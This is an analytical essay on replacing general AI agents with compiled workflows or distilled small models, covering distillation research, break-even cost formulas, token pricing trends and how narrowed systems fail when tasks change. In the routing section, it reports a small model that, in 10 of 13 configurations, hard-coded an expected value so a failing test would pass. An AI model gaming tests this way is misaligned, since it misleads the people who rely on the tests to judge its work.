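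The evidence for the first claim is benchmark comparisons. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Many of these comparisons use older large models, so they don't show that small models can match the best current ones. This may not matter for a stable task. Pulling the date from an invoice doesn't get harder each year, so once a small model can do it well enough, better large models give the owner little reason to switch back.

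The argument for a small model's suitability is that an agent's prompts and tools already confine the large model to a small part of what it can do. The surrounding program also usually needs answers in one exact format, and a model trained only on that format is less likely to use another. Small models are also easier to correct, since fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) takes only a few hours of computing on graphics chips. The argument for efficiency is that serving a small model reduces delay, energy use and computation by a factor of ten to thirty.

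The paper proposes six steps for converting an agent:

1. Log the agent's model and tool calls, except those that handle conversation with users.
2. Collect about 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal and confidential data.
3. Group similar calls to find recurring jobs.
4. Choose a small model for each job.
5. Fine-tune it on that job's examples, with distillation from the large model where this helps.
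6. Retrain the small models, and the router that assigns requests to them, as usage changes.

This procedure fits single calls better than whole agents, because the logs contain only situations that the large model got into. When a program calls a small model for one date and then takes over again, the model has little chance to reach a situation outside the logs, but a small model that chooses 20 actions in a row faces the problem of the open menu. The procedure also doesn't test the small model on requests unlike those in the logs.

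The paper offers four replies to the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation. First, studies of how performance scales with size usually hold the model's design constant, although small models benefit from different designs. Second, those studies leave out fine-tuning. Third, a small model can use more computation on each answer. Fourth, agents break problems into parts so simple that broad understanding adds little. The last reply is convincing only if something other than the small model can break the problems down, and in many agents a large model does this.

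A second objection is that large providers keep their hardware busy, while a firm's specialised model may sit idle and still need staff to maintain it. The paper concedes that this question is open and depends on the case, and that large models have a head start in deployment. OpenAI's wind-down of its fine-tuning service has since added a barrier for firms that relied on it.

The paper estimates the share of model calls that specialised small models could handle in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates are judgments about the kinds of work each agent does, and nobody tested them by replacing the calls and measuring the results.

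### What familiar tests miss

Wang and colleagues measured what students lose, starting with a small synthetic experiment in which they controlled all the training data. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning to make a teacher that could solve problems with 11 to 14. A student that started from the same model, as it was before reinforcement learning, gained 93 to 96% as much as the teacher on problems of 11 to 14 operations. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on, it gained only 76 to 86% as much.

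Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the student. They made three teachers by training copies of the same model on different sets of maths problems. After on-policy distillation, the students scored 97% as high as their teachers on tests like the training problems. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 percentage points below the base model they had started from. Across all the maths experiments, including some with several teachers, students reached 96 to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests like the training problems, but scored 2 to 16% below the base model on tests unlike them.

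Wang and colleagues sorted the tests in a way that makes this look somewhat stronger than it is. They called a test in-distribution if all three specialist teachers kept more than 97% of the base model's score on it. At least one teacher had therefore already got worse on each out-of-distribution test, so it isn't surprising that students who copied those teachers got worse too. The two groups do also differ in difficulty, with school-level and standard maths problems in one and competition problems in the other.

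In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by replacing the specialists with Qwen3-32B, a larger general model that mostly outperformed the students' base model, including on competition problems. The students reached 99% of the teacher's score on familiar tests but scored 3 points below the base model on the competition problems. A good teacher was not enough, because its answers to the training problems showed the students little of what it could do.

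The gap disappeared when they kept the stronger teacher and replaced 10% of the school-level problems with problems from OpenR1, a broader collection. The student then beat the base model on all five tests. On the hardest tests, this comparison counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, while the earlier ones averaged over the attempts, so the size of the improvement can't be compared directly. The experiment also doesn't show whether broader data would be enough with a weaker teacher. Wang and colleagues partly recovered performance with a specialist teacher by adding coding problems on which the student copied its own base model. This improved five of eight out-of-distribution scores but lowered the school-level score by 0.2 points.

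Lower accuracy on competition problems may not matter to a firm that wants a model to mark school arithmetic, but it does matter if the firm treats a 97% match on familiar cases as evidence that the student can replace the teacher in general.

Students also had trouble combining skills they had learned separately. In one experiment, distillation improved a student's coding and its handling of long documents, but its score on coding questions about long documents stayed at 44%. The student's two teachers scored 50% and 58% on those questions. An agent's work often combines skills, so testing each skill separately could miss this problem.

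### Broader training and ActionOPD

Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) showed in *ActionOPD* that students can improve on tasks outside their training. Their method rewards the student for choosing the same action as the teacher, even if the wording differs. If an airline's assistant must refuse a change to a basic-economy ticket, "tickets cannot be changed" and "changes are not permitted" count as the same action. At each step, the student generates four responses and the teacher generates three. The student earns a reward for each response that matches one of the teacher's, and the best-scoring response determines what happens next. The method needs only the teacher's responses, not its probabilities, so the teacher can be a closed model from another company.

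Yuan and colleagues trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 6,697 tool-use tasks from more than 800 simulated environments. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points on four agent benchmarks not used in training. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about broad data, since these students practised on a far wider range of situations than a set of school maths problems provides. The models' starting abilities also help to explain the difference. Qwen3-8B was already good at maths, so training could make it worse, while the base models in the agent experiments were poor at using tools.

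Training still closed only 11 to 17% of the gap between the students and their teachers. The students averaged 36 to 40% after training, while the teachers averaged 66% and 71%. On AppWorld, the simulated apps from the alarm example, the best student completed 18% of the ordinary tasks and its teacher completed 85%. Small models may be able to take over particular jobs from these teachers, but these results don't support replacing the teachers for every job.

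Yuan and colleagues also compared three forms of distillation on simulated customer service, using the same student, teacher and training tasks. On a single attempt at a new task, the student succeeded 37.5% of the time after imitating recorded runs, 39.6% after token-level on-policy distillation, and 40.0% after ActionOPD. But when success meant completing a task on all four attempts, imitation did best, at 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for token-level distillation and 14.2% for ActionOPD. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks. Still, they are a reason to consider plain imitation for a settled task, since the owner of such a task mostly wants the same thing done correctly every time.

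### Students inherit their teachers' strengths and losses

Wang and colleagues' students copied specialists, and how a specialist is trained affects its students. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, trained specialists in chemistry, physics and low-resource languages on question-answer pairs. Each specialist then wrote out its reasoning on questions from its field, and a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B learned from the examples that passed a quality filter. All the students had the same training procedure and number of examples, so they differed only in the text they learned from.

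The chemistry results show the pattern. The scores outside chemistry come from tests of general reasoning, maths and coding.

| Specialist's training | Specialist, chemistry | Specialist, outside | Student, chemistry | Student, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 19 | 42 | – | – |
| All weights | 60 | 34 | 41 | 25 |
| Small added set of weights (LoRA) | 29 | 43 | 30 | 35 |
| Selected layers only | 30 | 44 | 30 | 42 |

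Training all the weights produced the model that was best at chemistry but also the narrowest, and the student that copied it showed both effects. The student probably became narrow because the larger model's text taught it to skip the reasoning that other tasks need. Before training, the larger model wrote about 2,500 words of reasoning per question. Afterwards, it produced a complete piece of reasoning only 9% of the time, and those pieces averaged 233 words.

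Across 27 pairs of scores from the three fields, the specialists' and students' results had a rank correlation of 0.96. Part of that correlation is trivial, because every model scored about 90 on the main physics test and far lower on translation. A stricter analysis that compared models only within each field still showed a clear link. Tu and colleagues got better evidence by penalising the chemistry specialist for drifting away from the original model. As they increased the penalty, the specialist got worse at chemistry and better at everything else, and so did its student. A similar pattern appeared when the specialist and student came from different model families.

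Most of the variation in Tu and colleagues' study is in how much general ability the specialists had lost, so these results need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a student can get worse even with a strong general teacher. Together, the two studies suggest that students readily inherit a teacher's losses, but inherit its strengths mainly where the training data lets the teacher show them.

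By contrast, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, used distillation while training a model from scratch on general web text, and it improved predictions on other kinds of text more than on the training corpus. A weaker teacher also helped more than the strongest one. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained 4.3% on a range of benchmarks from a teacher of its own size that had been trained for longer, and 2.8% from a teacher with 8 billion parameters and the same long training. Narrowing therefore comes from the choice of training data and the abilities the teacher has already lost, rather than from distillation itself.

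### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

All the students so far, except those in the synthetic experiments and in Lu and Liu's, started as general models already trained on large amounts of text. Training a narrow model on the narrow task alone would take less compute. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested when this is possible, using an artificial task with a clear hierarchy. In each simple version, the model must determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. In the composite version, it must do the same for all 16 bits from four simple versions.

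None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. When training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples. A network that has learned the simple tasks can combine their four answers, which is much easier than discovering the pattern in 16 bits directly.

Michaud and colleagues stress that the composite task is contrived and that many narrow systems need no broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be trained on a library of text. Office work may be closer to the composite task, since replying to a complaint depends on grammar, tone, the firm's policy and some idea of what annoys people. If so, a good narrow model for office work requires training a general model first, and general models would still be needed even when they no longer do the daily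 work.

Another approach is pruning, which removes the parts of a general model that the task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, and then trained it further on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than a new model distilled from a larger one. But their distilled models started from random weights, and firms usually start from a pretrained small model, so the result doesn't show that pruning beats the usual practice.

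Pruning a model for one task may also leave it with abilities its owner meant to remove. In the networks trained on the artificial task, Michaud and colleagues often removed as much as they could while keeping one composite skill, and found that a little retraining brought back part of another. They didn't test whether the pruned Python model had lost its other abilities.

### Cheaper, but no easier to read

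A distilled student is cheaper to run because it uses fewer weights to produce each token, but the saving per run also depends on how many tokens it writes. Cao and colleagues' imitation-trained students averaged about 16,000 tokens per task, including repeated failed attempts, so an owner who compares only the price per token could overestimate the saving. Many students still plan as they run, writing out reasoning and choosing their own steps, so they are narrower and cheaper agents but not fixed policies in the full sense.

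Like its teacher, the student is opaque because its behavior is encoded in its weights, 8 billion of them in this case. A reviewer can't read a list of the answers it permits, as they can with the compiled alarm workflow. Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's outputs, which many different arrangements of weights can do. An owner can't tell from the weights how the student will handle an unusual request, or whether it has picked up hidden traits or lost safeguards during training.

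The skills in the weights aren't neatly separated either. Michaud and colleagues pruned the Python model and found that, after retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. With this method, they could not find a distinct set of Python neurons to keep. They hope that the computation a network performs on any one task is simpler than the whole network, perhaps simple enough to write as a short program. If so, a distilled model might one day be a step toward a script that a person can check.

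## When narrowing pays for itself

The owner of an agent pays upfront to replace it with a compiled workflow or a distilled student model, then saves a little each time the cheaper system does a job the agent would have done. Whether the savings cover the initial cost depends mostly on how often the task recurs before it changes, and on how cheap the agent would have become in the meantime.

### The break-even count

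Let C be the cost of building the narrowed system, a the agent's cost per run, and r the narrowed system's cost per run. Each run saves a − r, so N runs save N(a − r). The owner breaks even when this equals C, which gives

N = C / (a − r).

García-Carrasco and colleagues measured all three costs for their AppWorld tasks, using October 2026 prices. Their agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model.

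| Task | Build, C | Agent, a | Workflow, r | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 11.0 cents | 0.225 cents | 0.002 cents | 50 runs |
| Alarms | 6.3 cents | 0.157 cents | 0.003 cents | 41 runs |
| Songs | 12.6 cents | 0.411 cents | 0 | 31 runs |

The song workflow cost the most to build but broke even soonest, because the agent was most expensive on that task. The 98-fold saving on the median run has little effect on the break-even count, because once r is tiny compared with a, reducing it further saves almost nothing. If the alarm workflow became ten times cheaper to run, its break-even count would fall by less than one run.

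The build cost C has two parts. If the owner buys k traces at a cost of a each, and compiling them costs B, then

N = (ka + B) / (a − r).

For the alarms, 14 traces cost 2.2 cents and the compilation cost 4.1 cents. A firm whose agent already does the task gets the traces as a by-product, which lowers the break-even count from 41 to 27. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make compilation less worthwhile. The same model produced the traces and compiled them, so a fall in its price would reduce ka, B and a in the formula together and leave N almost unchanged.

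Distillation usually needs far more runs. The procedure in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* starts with at least 10,000 examples. If the firm has to buy them from the teacher at the normal price, the student must handle more than 10,000 calls to repay the cost of the examples alone, however cheap it is to run. Examples already in the firm's logs cost almost nothing, so distillation makes most sense for work the firm already does in large volumes.

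### How long the task stays the same

Suppose a task runs v times a week, and each week there is a chance h that it changes enough to make the workflow useless. The workflow then lasts 1/h weeks on average and handles about v/h runs. Building it is worthwhile, on average, only if v/h is greater than N, the break-even number of runs.

If one person makes the alarm request once a week and the app changes every 26 weeks, the workflow runs 26 times between changes. It needs 41 runs to repay its cost, so it never does. If the changes come at random, with an average gap of 26 weeks, about one workflow in five would last the necessary 41 weeks, but the owner would still lose money on average. If 1,000 people make the request every week, the same workflow runs 26,000 times, far more than it needs to repay its cost.

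This calculation assumes that a change destroys the whole investment. Some changes will need only a small repair, which would make narrowing more attractive.

### An hour of somebody's time

These build costs exclude human labour. Suppose the owner pays someone $60 to spend an hour reviewing the alarm workflow before it goes into use. The workflow saves about 0.15 cents per run, so the review alone takes about 39,000 runs to repay. A thousand weekly users are no longer enough, because their 26,000 runs save only $40, which would pay for 40 minutes of review each time the app changes.

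The number is so large because the agent costs so little per run. If an agent cost 50 cents per run and its replacement cost almost nothing, the same hour would pay for itself after about 120 runs.

The time saved can be worth far more than the computing saved. The alarm workflow finishes about 37 seconds sooner than the agent. If someone is waiting and their time is worth $60 an hour, each run saves another 62 cents, and the review pays for itself in fewer than 100 runs. But many agents work in the background, where the delay may cost nothing.

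AI has removed most of the cost of writing the program. Compiling the alarm workflow cost 4.1 cents, while an hour of a programmer's time at $60 would cost nearly 1,500 times as much. Human review doesn't get cheaper when model prices fall. If those prices fall tenfold, an unreviewed workflow still needs about the same number of runs to break even, but a reviewed one needs about ten times as many. Falling model prices therefore create an incentive to narrow with little human checking, which is worrying for tasks where mistakes matter.

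### Errors that nobody notices

A narrowed system that fails visibly can hand the task back to the agent, at the cost of some delay. An unnoticed error is more expensive because its consequences continue. Let e be the number of extra unnoticed errors the narrowed system makes per run, compared with the agent, and let L be the average loss from each. The break-even count becomes

N = C / (a − r − eL).

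If eL is larger than a − r, the narrowed system loses money on every run, however many runs there are.

If a wrongly disabled alarm costs its owner $10, one extra error in 6,500 runs cancels the savings on computing. Passing 30 tests is weak evidence that errors are that rare. The owner would need about 19,500 runs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the workflow's error rate was below one in 6,500.

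The cost of unnoticed errors can also favour narrowing, because agents make them too. In the office tasks that Sabouri and colleagues tested, the compiled programs were right every time, unlike the agents. If a workflow avoids one $10 error in every hundred runs, it saves ten cents per run, about 65 times what it saves on computing. An hour of review then pays for itself after about 600 runs. For cheap agents doing work of any consequence, the gain in reliability from narrowing probably matters more than the savings on computing.

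### When the agent gets cheaper too

The calculations so far treat the agent's price as constant. Suppose instead that it falls continuously at rate g, so that after t weeks a run costs a × e^(−gt). Treat h as a hazard rate, which is the chance per week that a workflow still in use stops working. The chance that it has survived t weeks is then e^(−ht), and the expected saving over its life is

∫ v e^(−ht) (a e^(−gt) − r) dt = v [ a/(h + g) − r/h ],

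where the integral runs from the day the workflow goes into use. The owner should build the workflow if this is greater than C.

The first term, va/(h + g), is what the agent would have cost on the runs the workflow takes over. A higher h reduces the number of those runs, and a higher g reduces what the agent would have cost on each. Because the two rates are added, a falling agent price reduces this term just as an extra risk of the task changing would. The second term, vr/h, is the cost of running the workflow over its expected life of 1/h weeks. It doesn't contain g because the formula holds r constant, although any model calls inside the workflow would probably get cheaper too.

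Estimates of g vary widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold per year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

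The cost of a given level of performance fell 75-fold per year when that level was new, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. The slower rate is probably the better guide here, because by the time a task has settled into a routine, models have usually been able to do it for some time.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu's index tracks list prices per token across the whole market and adjusts them for the models' abilities. It fell by about 40% per year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but didn't fall from January to July 2026. The prices of individual models hardly moved. The index fell because new models were better than the old ones and cost about as much.

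The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which may use a smaller model or fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but couldn't establish from the data whether it had fallen. The data also covered too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold estimate.

The next table applies these rates to the alarm workflow for an app that changes every 26 weeks on average. The second column gives the expected saving over the workflow's life from a request made once a week.

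| Fall in the agent's price | Saving | Weekly requests needed, no review | Weekly requests needed, one-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 cents | 2 | 1,500 |
| 40% per year | 3.2 cents | 2 | 1,900 |
| 4.7-fold per year | 2.2 cents | 3 | 2,700 |
| 13-fold per year | 1.7 cents | 4 | 3,500 |

Even the fastest fall barely weakens the case for an unreviewed workflow, because the workflow repays its cost quickly. But the same fall more than doubles the number of requests needed to justify a reviewed one.

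The faster rates may overstate how much an agent's owner would save. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real work. To get most of the reduction, the owner also has to move the agent to a new model and check that it still does the job.

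### Falling prices and rising bills

An agent's cost per run is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems. An average problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary multi-turn conversation about code. Most of the cost came from input, because the agent sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step.

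This compares different kinds of work, so it doesn't show that agents are using more tokens on the same task each year. It does help explain why a firm's bill can rise when it moves from chatbots to agents, even if the price per token falls. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese article on corporate AI budgets, reports that agent tools had tripled companies' AI bills despite lower token prices.

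The cost of an agent is also hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The expensive runs were not reliably better, and in them the model often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. An owner who estimates the agent's cost per run from only one or two runs could easily get the break-even count wrong by a factor of two.

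In early 2026, some technology firms encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". By June, they had reversed course because of the cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard of the heaviest users. Uber had spent its AI coding budget for the year by April, according to Zhang, and limited each employee to $1,500 per month for each tool. Citing an index of business spending, Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that the heaviest-spending firms were paying about $7,500 per employee per month.

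Companies were still cutting AI spending in the autumn. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) reports that Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was planning further cuts. Other firms disagreed with capping AI budgets. Databricks, a data company, set no limit for its engineers.

These reports show that firms care about cost, but they are weak evidence for narrowing. The firms mostly responded with spending caps and cheaper models, neither of which requires identifying a recurring task. Much of the spending also went to programming, where one request may be very different from the next. A cap can work against narrowing if it leaves staff no budget to build a workflow that would save money later.

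### Saving money without narrowing

A fair calculation compares the cost of the narrowed system with that of the cheapest version of the agent that still does the task well, and owners can make an agent cheaper in several ways.

One is prompt caching. An agent sends much the same text to the model at every step, so the provider can store its processing of the repeated part and charge less to reuse it. In the AppWorld experiment, 88% of the agent's input tokens came from the cache. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that an average run, which cost 0.26 cents, would have cost 2.96 cents without caching. Caching therefore cut the agent's cost elevenfold without removing any of its abilities. On these averages, caching raises the number of runs needed to pay for an hour of review from about 2,000 to about 23,000.

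Owners can also give agents better instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different descriptions of the same programming tasks and found that careful descriptions could substantially reduce token use on some of them. Someone has to spend time writing a better description, but they would have to work out much of it before compiling the task anyway.

Routing sends easy requests to cheap general models and hard ones to expensive models. This can save a lot because prices vary widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices from 1 cent to $150 per million tokens. Demand for routing grew as companies' AI bills rose. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), a Bain consultant describes companies that used Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for everything, including writing emails.

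Suppose a router could send the alarm request to a general model that does the job equally well at a fifth of the cost. If the workflow still cost 6.3 cents to build, its break-even count would rise from 41 runs to about 225. Routing also keeps working when the app changes, because the cheaper model is still a general agent.

But a cheap model needs checking, and the checks cost money. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a setup in which a small model on the engineer's own machine did most of the work and expensive models did the planning and reviewing. The small model was good at making changes that someone had already specified, but much worse at judging its own work. Mane gave it a task that should have ended in a failing test, and in 10 of 13 configurations it wrote the expected value into the code so that the test passed.

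Mane proposes having the expensive model check the finished change without reading everything the small model read. Otherwise, the owner pays for the same tokens again at a higher price. One engineer ran these tests on models from one family, so the failure rate may not apply elsewhere, but anyone using a router needs to count the cost of checking.

The owner can also wait for the next model. This works well for tasks that run a few times a month, because the agent's bill is small and one new model can reduce the cost of hundreds of such tasks. Waiting is a worse choice for frequent tasks. For example, a firm that handles 1,000 alarm requests per week pays $1.57 per week for the agent while it waits, when it could have built the workflow for 6 cents. Waiting makes more sense when the build needs expensive human work and the agent's price is falling quickly.

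### The extent of the market

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the extent of the market limits the division of labour, because specialists need enough customers. A nailer who makes a thousand nails a day would make 300,000 in a working year, but Smith thought a remote part of the Scottish Highlands couldn't use even one day's output in that time. Nobody there could live by making nails, and farmers had to do their own butchering, baking and brewing.

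George Stigler applied the argument to firms in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951). In a young industry, firms do most stages of production themselves because no single stage is big enough to support a specialist. As the industry grows, specialists take over some stages and serve many firms. If the industry shrinks, the remaining firms may have to take the work back.

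The extent of the market for a narrowed system is roughly v/h, the number of runs it can serve before the task changes. Suppose a firm's agents handle 10,000 requests per week at the alarm task's costs. Half of the requests belong to ten common tasks, with 500 requests each, and the rest are all different. If tasks change every 26 weeks on average, a workflow for one common task runs 13,000 times and saves about $20 in total, enough to build it and pay someone to review it for 20 minutes. The other 5,000 requests don't repeat, so a workflow for any one of them could not recover its cost. They stay with the general agent even if each would be easy to compile.

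A general model can serve these rare tasks because its developer spreads the cost of training across all of them. Together they can be a very large market, even though each one is tiny.

Stigler's argument also gives reason to expect that companies serving many users will do the narrowing. A phone maker might have millions of users who make the same alarm request, and a software supplier can build one workflow for a task that each of its customers does only occasionally. This works only if the customers do the task in the same way. If every firm has its own rules for approving an expense, the market for each version may be too small to justify a separate workflow, and firms would then continue to use the general agent.

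### What the suppliers want

A company that sells tokens loses revenue when its customers narrow their tasks. It can respond by lowering its price. If the price will then stay the same, a customer gains from narrowing only when

a > r + hC/v.

For a customer with 5,000 alarm requests per week and an hour of review to pay for, the right-hand side is about 0.05 cents, roughly a third of what the agent costs. The supplier would have to cut its price by two thirds to keep that customer's business. If it offers everyone the same price, it also gives up two thirds of its revenue from rare tasks that nobody would have narrowed, so it may prefer to lose some of the most repetitive work. Caching discounts are a cheaper response because they reduce the price mainly for agents that repeatedly send the same text.

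Current prices may also be artificially low. Landymore argues that model companies are subsidising tokens to win customers. If the subsidies ended, the agent's price would rise, making g negative for a while, and narrowing would pay for itself sooner.

Other suppliers gain when customers spend less on expensive models. Microsoft and Databricks sell tools that monitor and limit AI spending, and Zhang reports that Microsoft planned to let customers replace the Anthropic models in one of its office products with cheaper ones. These companies are useful to a customer who wants to cut costs, but they mostly sell routing and a choice of models. It isn't clear that they have much reason to help a customer stop using models altogether.

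Contracts give the model companies some control over distillation. As of 2025, the commercial terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. It is hard to decide which models count as competing. A small model that reads dates from one firm's invoices hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a customer-service model that the firm sells to others might. OpenAI's terms made exceptions for classifiers that a customer keeps to itself and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models, though the second exception matters less now that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service.

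A compiled workflow is a program, so a ban on training competing models doesn't obviously cover it. A firm that wants to train a student model can choose an open-weight teacher with a more permissive licence. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in 2025 under terms that expressly allow distillation. Otherwise, the firm may have to add the cost of legal advice to C. At the alarm workflow's rate of saving, one hour of advice at $300 would take another 195,000 runs to repay.

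## What happens when the task changes

When a task changes, a workflow's loss of value depends on what changed and whether anyone notices, although the break-even formulas assumed that any change makes the workflow worthless. A failure is visible if the run stops, for example because the program can't read a reply and raises an error. In a silent failure, the run finishes and reports success with the wrong result, and the system may make the same mistake on every similar case.

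### Four kinds of change

The alarm workflow could face new data (a user with different alarms), new wording (a request for a "lie-in"), a changed tool (an app update that renames an operation) or a changed goal (a medication alarm that must now stay on). Narrowed systems vary widely in how they handle these changes.

| What changes | Script or compiled workflow | Small trained model | How failure usually looks |
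|---|---|---|---|
| Data of the same kind | Usually survives | Usually survives | Silent, if a value assumed to be fixed turns out to vary |
| Wording | Survives where a model reads the request, but a text pattern may not match | Usually survives | Visible if a pattern finds nothing, silent if it finds the wrong thing |
| Tool or screen | Often breaks | Copes with small changes | Either |
| Goal | Does not survive | Does not survive | Silent |

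When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled workflows from a single trace, the code fitted only the one sentence the compiler had seen, so new wording caused some of the workflows' problems. Sabouri and colleagues' first programs were 88 to 96% accurate but also failed on reworded requests, as well as on unusual cases. The researchers fixed this by having the coding agent plan before it wrote the program and by telling it where model calls belonged.

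A trained model handles a new phrase better because its training covered so much language. But it always produces some action, so a student model given a request it can't handle will usually return a confident wrong answer rather than an error. A workflow can prevent some of these wrong answers by letting the model reject all the options. In a simplified alarm workflow that García-Carrasco and colleagues use as an illustration, the model can answer that none of the listed alarms is the one the user means. The workflow then explains the problem and leaves the alarms unchanged.

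A changed goal is the hardest case because every step of the old workflow still works. If the medication alarm must now stay on, the workflow will switch it off and report success. A general agent would make the same mistake if nobody told it about the change. One sentence of instruction would probably correct the agent, whereas somebody has to rebuild the workflow or retrain the student.

### When the screen changes

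Many agents work through web pages, which change often. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains why stored skills break on them. The skills often identify a button by a number that the browser software assigns while the page is open. After the skill's first click, the page may reload, and the number may then refer to a different button or to nothing, so the skill may raise an error, do nothing, or press the wrong button. An ordinary agent avoids this by reading the page before each action. A skill could do the same by calling the model at every step, but that would remove most of the saving.

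A remedy that takes less work is to find parts of the page by their role, such as "the search input". *SCAFFOLD* (2026) tested this by shuffling the hidden labels in the page code every time a page loaded. Success fell by at most 2.1 percentage points with role-based skills, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 points for two other methods. Finding parts by role helps when a button has a new label, but not when the site has added a step.

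Larger changes lower success rates more. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested four methods of learning skills on 355 tasks in a code-hosting system, an online shop's control panel and a publishing system. The agents learned their skills on one version of each site, then worked on that version and another. They succeeded on 41% of tasks on average. This fell to 35% when the researchers altered the layout and page code, and to 19% when they added pop-ups that blocked clicks. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 10% to 17% and 28%, respectively.

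Broken skills can't explain most of the fall in success, because with two of the methods, agents used a skill in fewer than one in five tasks. Another method gives the model only written advice and has no stored actions to break, yet pop-ups cut its success rate from 50% to 22% on the familiar version of the sites. The agents in these tests ran on fairly small or older models, and stronger ones may handle pop-ups better. Even so, a general agent may not be a reliable backup for a script, since the same change could cause both to fail.

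Small trained models can also become tied to one design. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs, most modelled on different eras of the web. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on successful runs by a larger agent. When trained only on the oldest design, the model succeeded on 23.0% of tasks in that design, but on 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% in the next four. Without this training, it scored 18.8% on the last of those four, so the training had made it worse on a modern design.

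Students trained on five designs did much better, scoring 29.7% on an unseen sixth design, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model. They also had about five times as many training examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain. An owner who expects a site to change still has good reason to collect runs from more than one version of it.

### Checking before each step

A guard is a check that a narrowed system makes before it acts, to see whether it covers the case. Fallback means handing a case that fails the check to a general agent or a person. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that uses both to repeat tasks on phones, computers and websites.

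In one of Li's examples, an agent adds a contact named Emilia Gonzalez to a phone. PreAct turns the successful run into a program that takes the name and phone number as inputs. The program checks the screen before each action. For example, it checks that the button for a new contact is visible before pressing it, and that the form is open before typing the first name. If a check fails, the agent takes over from the current screen. Once the agent finishes the task, PreAct compiles its run into a new program, which may replace the old one.

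A successful replay needs no model calls between steps. On WebArena, the simulated websites, replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

The checks can still miss a failure. In the contact program, the check for an entered first name only looks for the last-name field, which appears on the form whether or not anyone has typed a name. The final step does not check the contact itself. Li recorded five programs that completed every step but left the task undone, including a contact program that pressed Save without creating a contact.

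PreAct therefore tests each new program before storing it. It resets the task, runs the program from the beginning, and uses the benchmark's own grader to check whether the task is done. Li compared the agent's first and second rounds on the same tasks, with and without this test. On 15 phone tasks, the agent solved an average of 1.2 more tasks in the second round with the test, and 1.4 fewer without it. On six desktop tasks, it solved 0.2 more with the test and 2.4 fewer without it.

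The checks between steps contributed much less. In three paired comparisons on the phone tasks, they added an average of 0.67 solved tasks out of 15, which could easily be chance. Li plausibly suggests that such short tasks rarely contain surprises. Still, PreAct's results mainly support testing the outcome rather than checking the screen.

On 12 WebArena tasks, the test rejected about 83% of the programs, so the large speedup applies only to the replays that work. At first, PreAct had nothing to run when the test rejected a program, and the average number of solved tasks fell from 6 in the first round to 2 in the second. Li then had the agent solve those tasks afresh, which raised the average to 6.25 but gave no speedup on those runs.

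PreAct can also choose the wrong program. It once applied a program for the Chrome browser to a task in the email app Thunderbird because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message". With stored programs from six desktop tasks, the system solved 56% of 30 unfamiliar tasks, compared with about 67% in a single run without stored programs. One run is a weak baseline, but failed replays do use up steps before the agent takes over.

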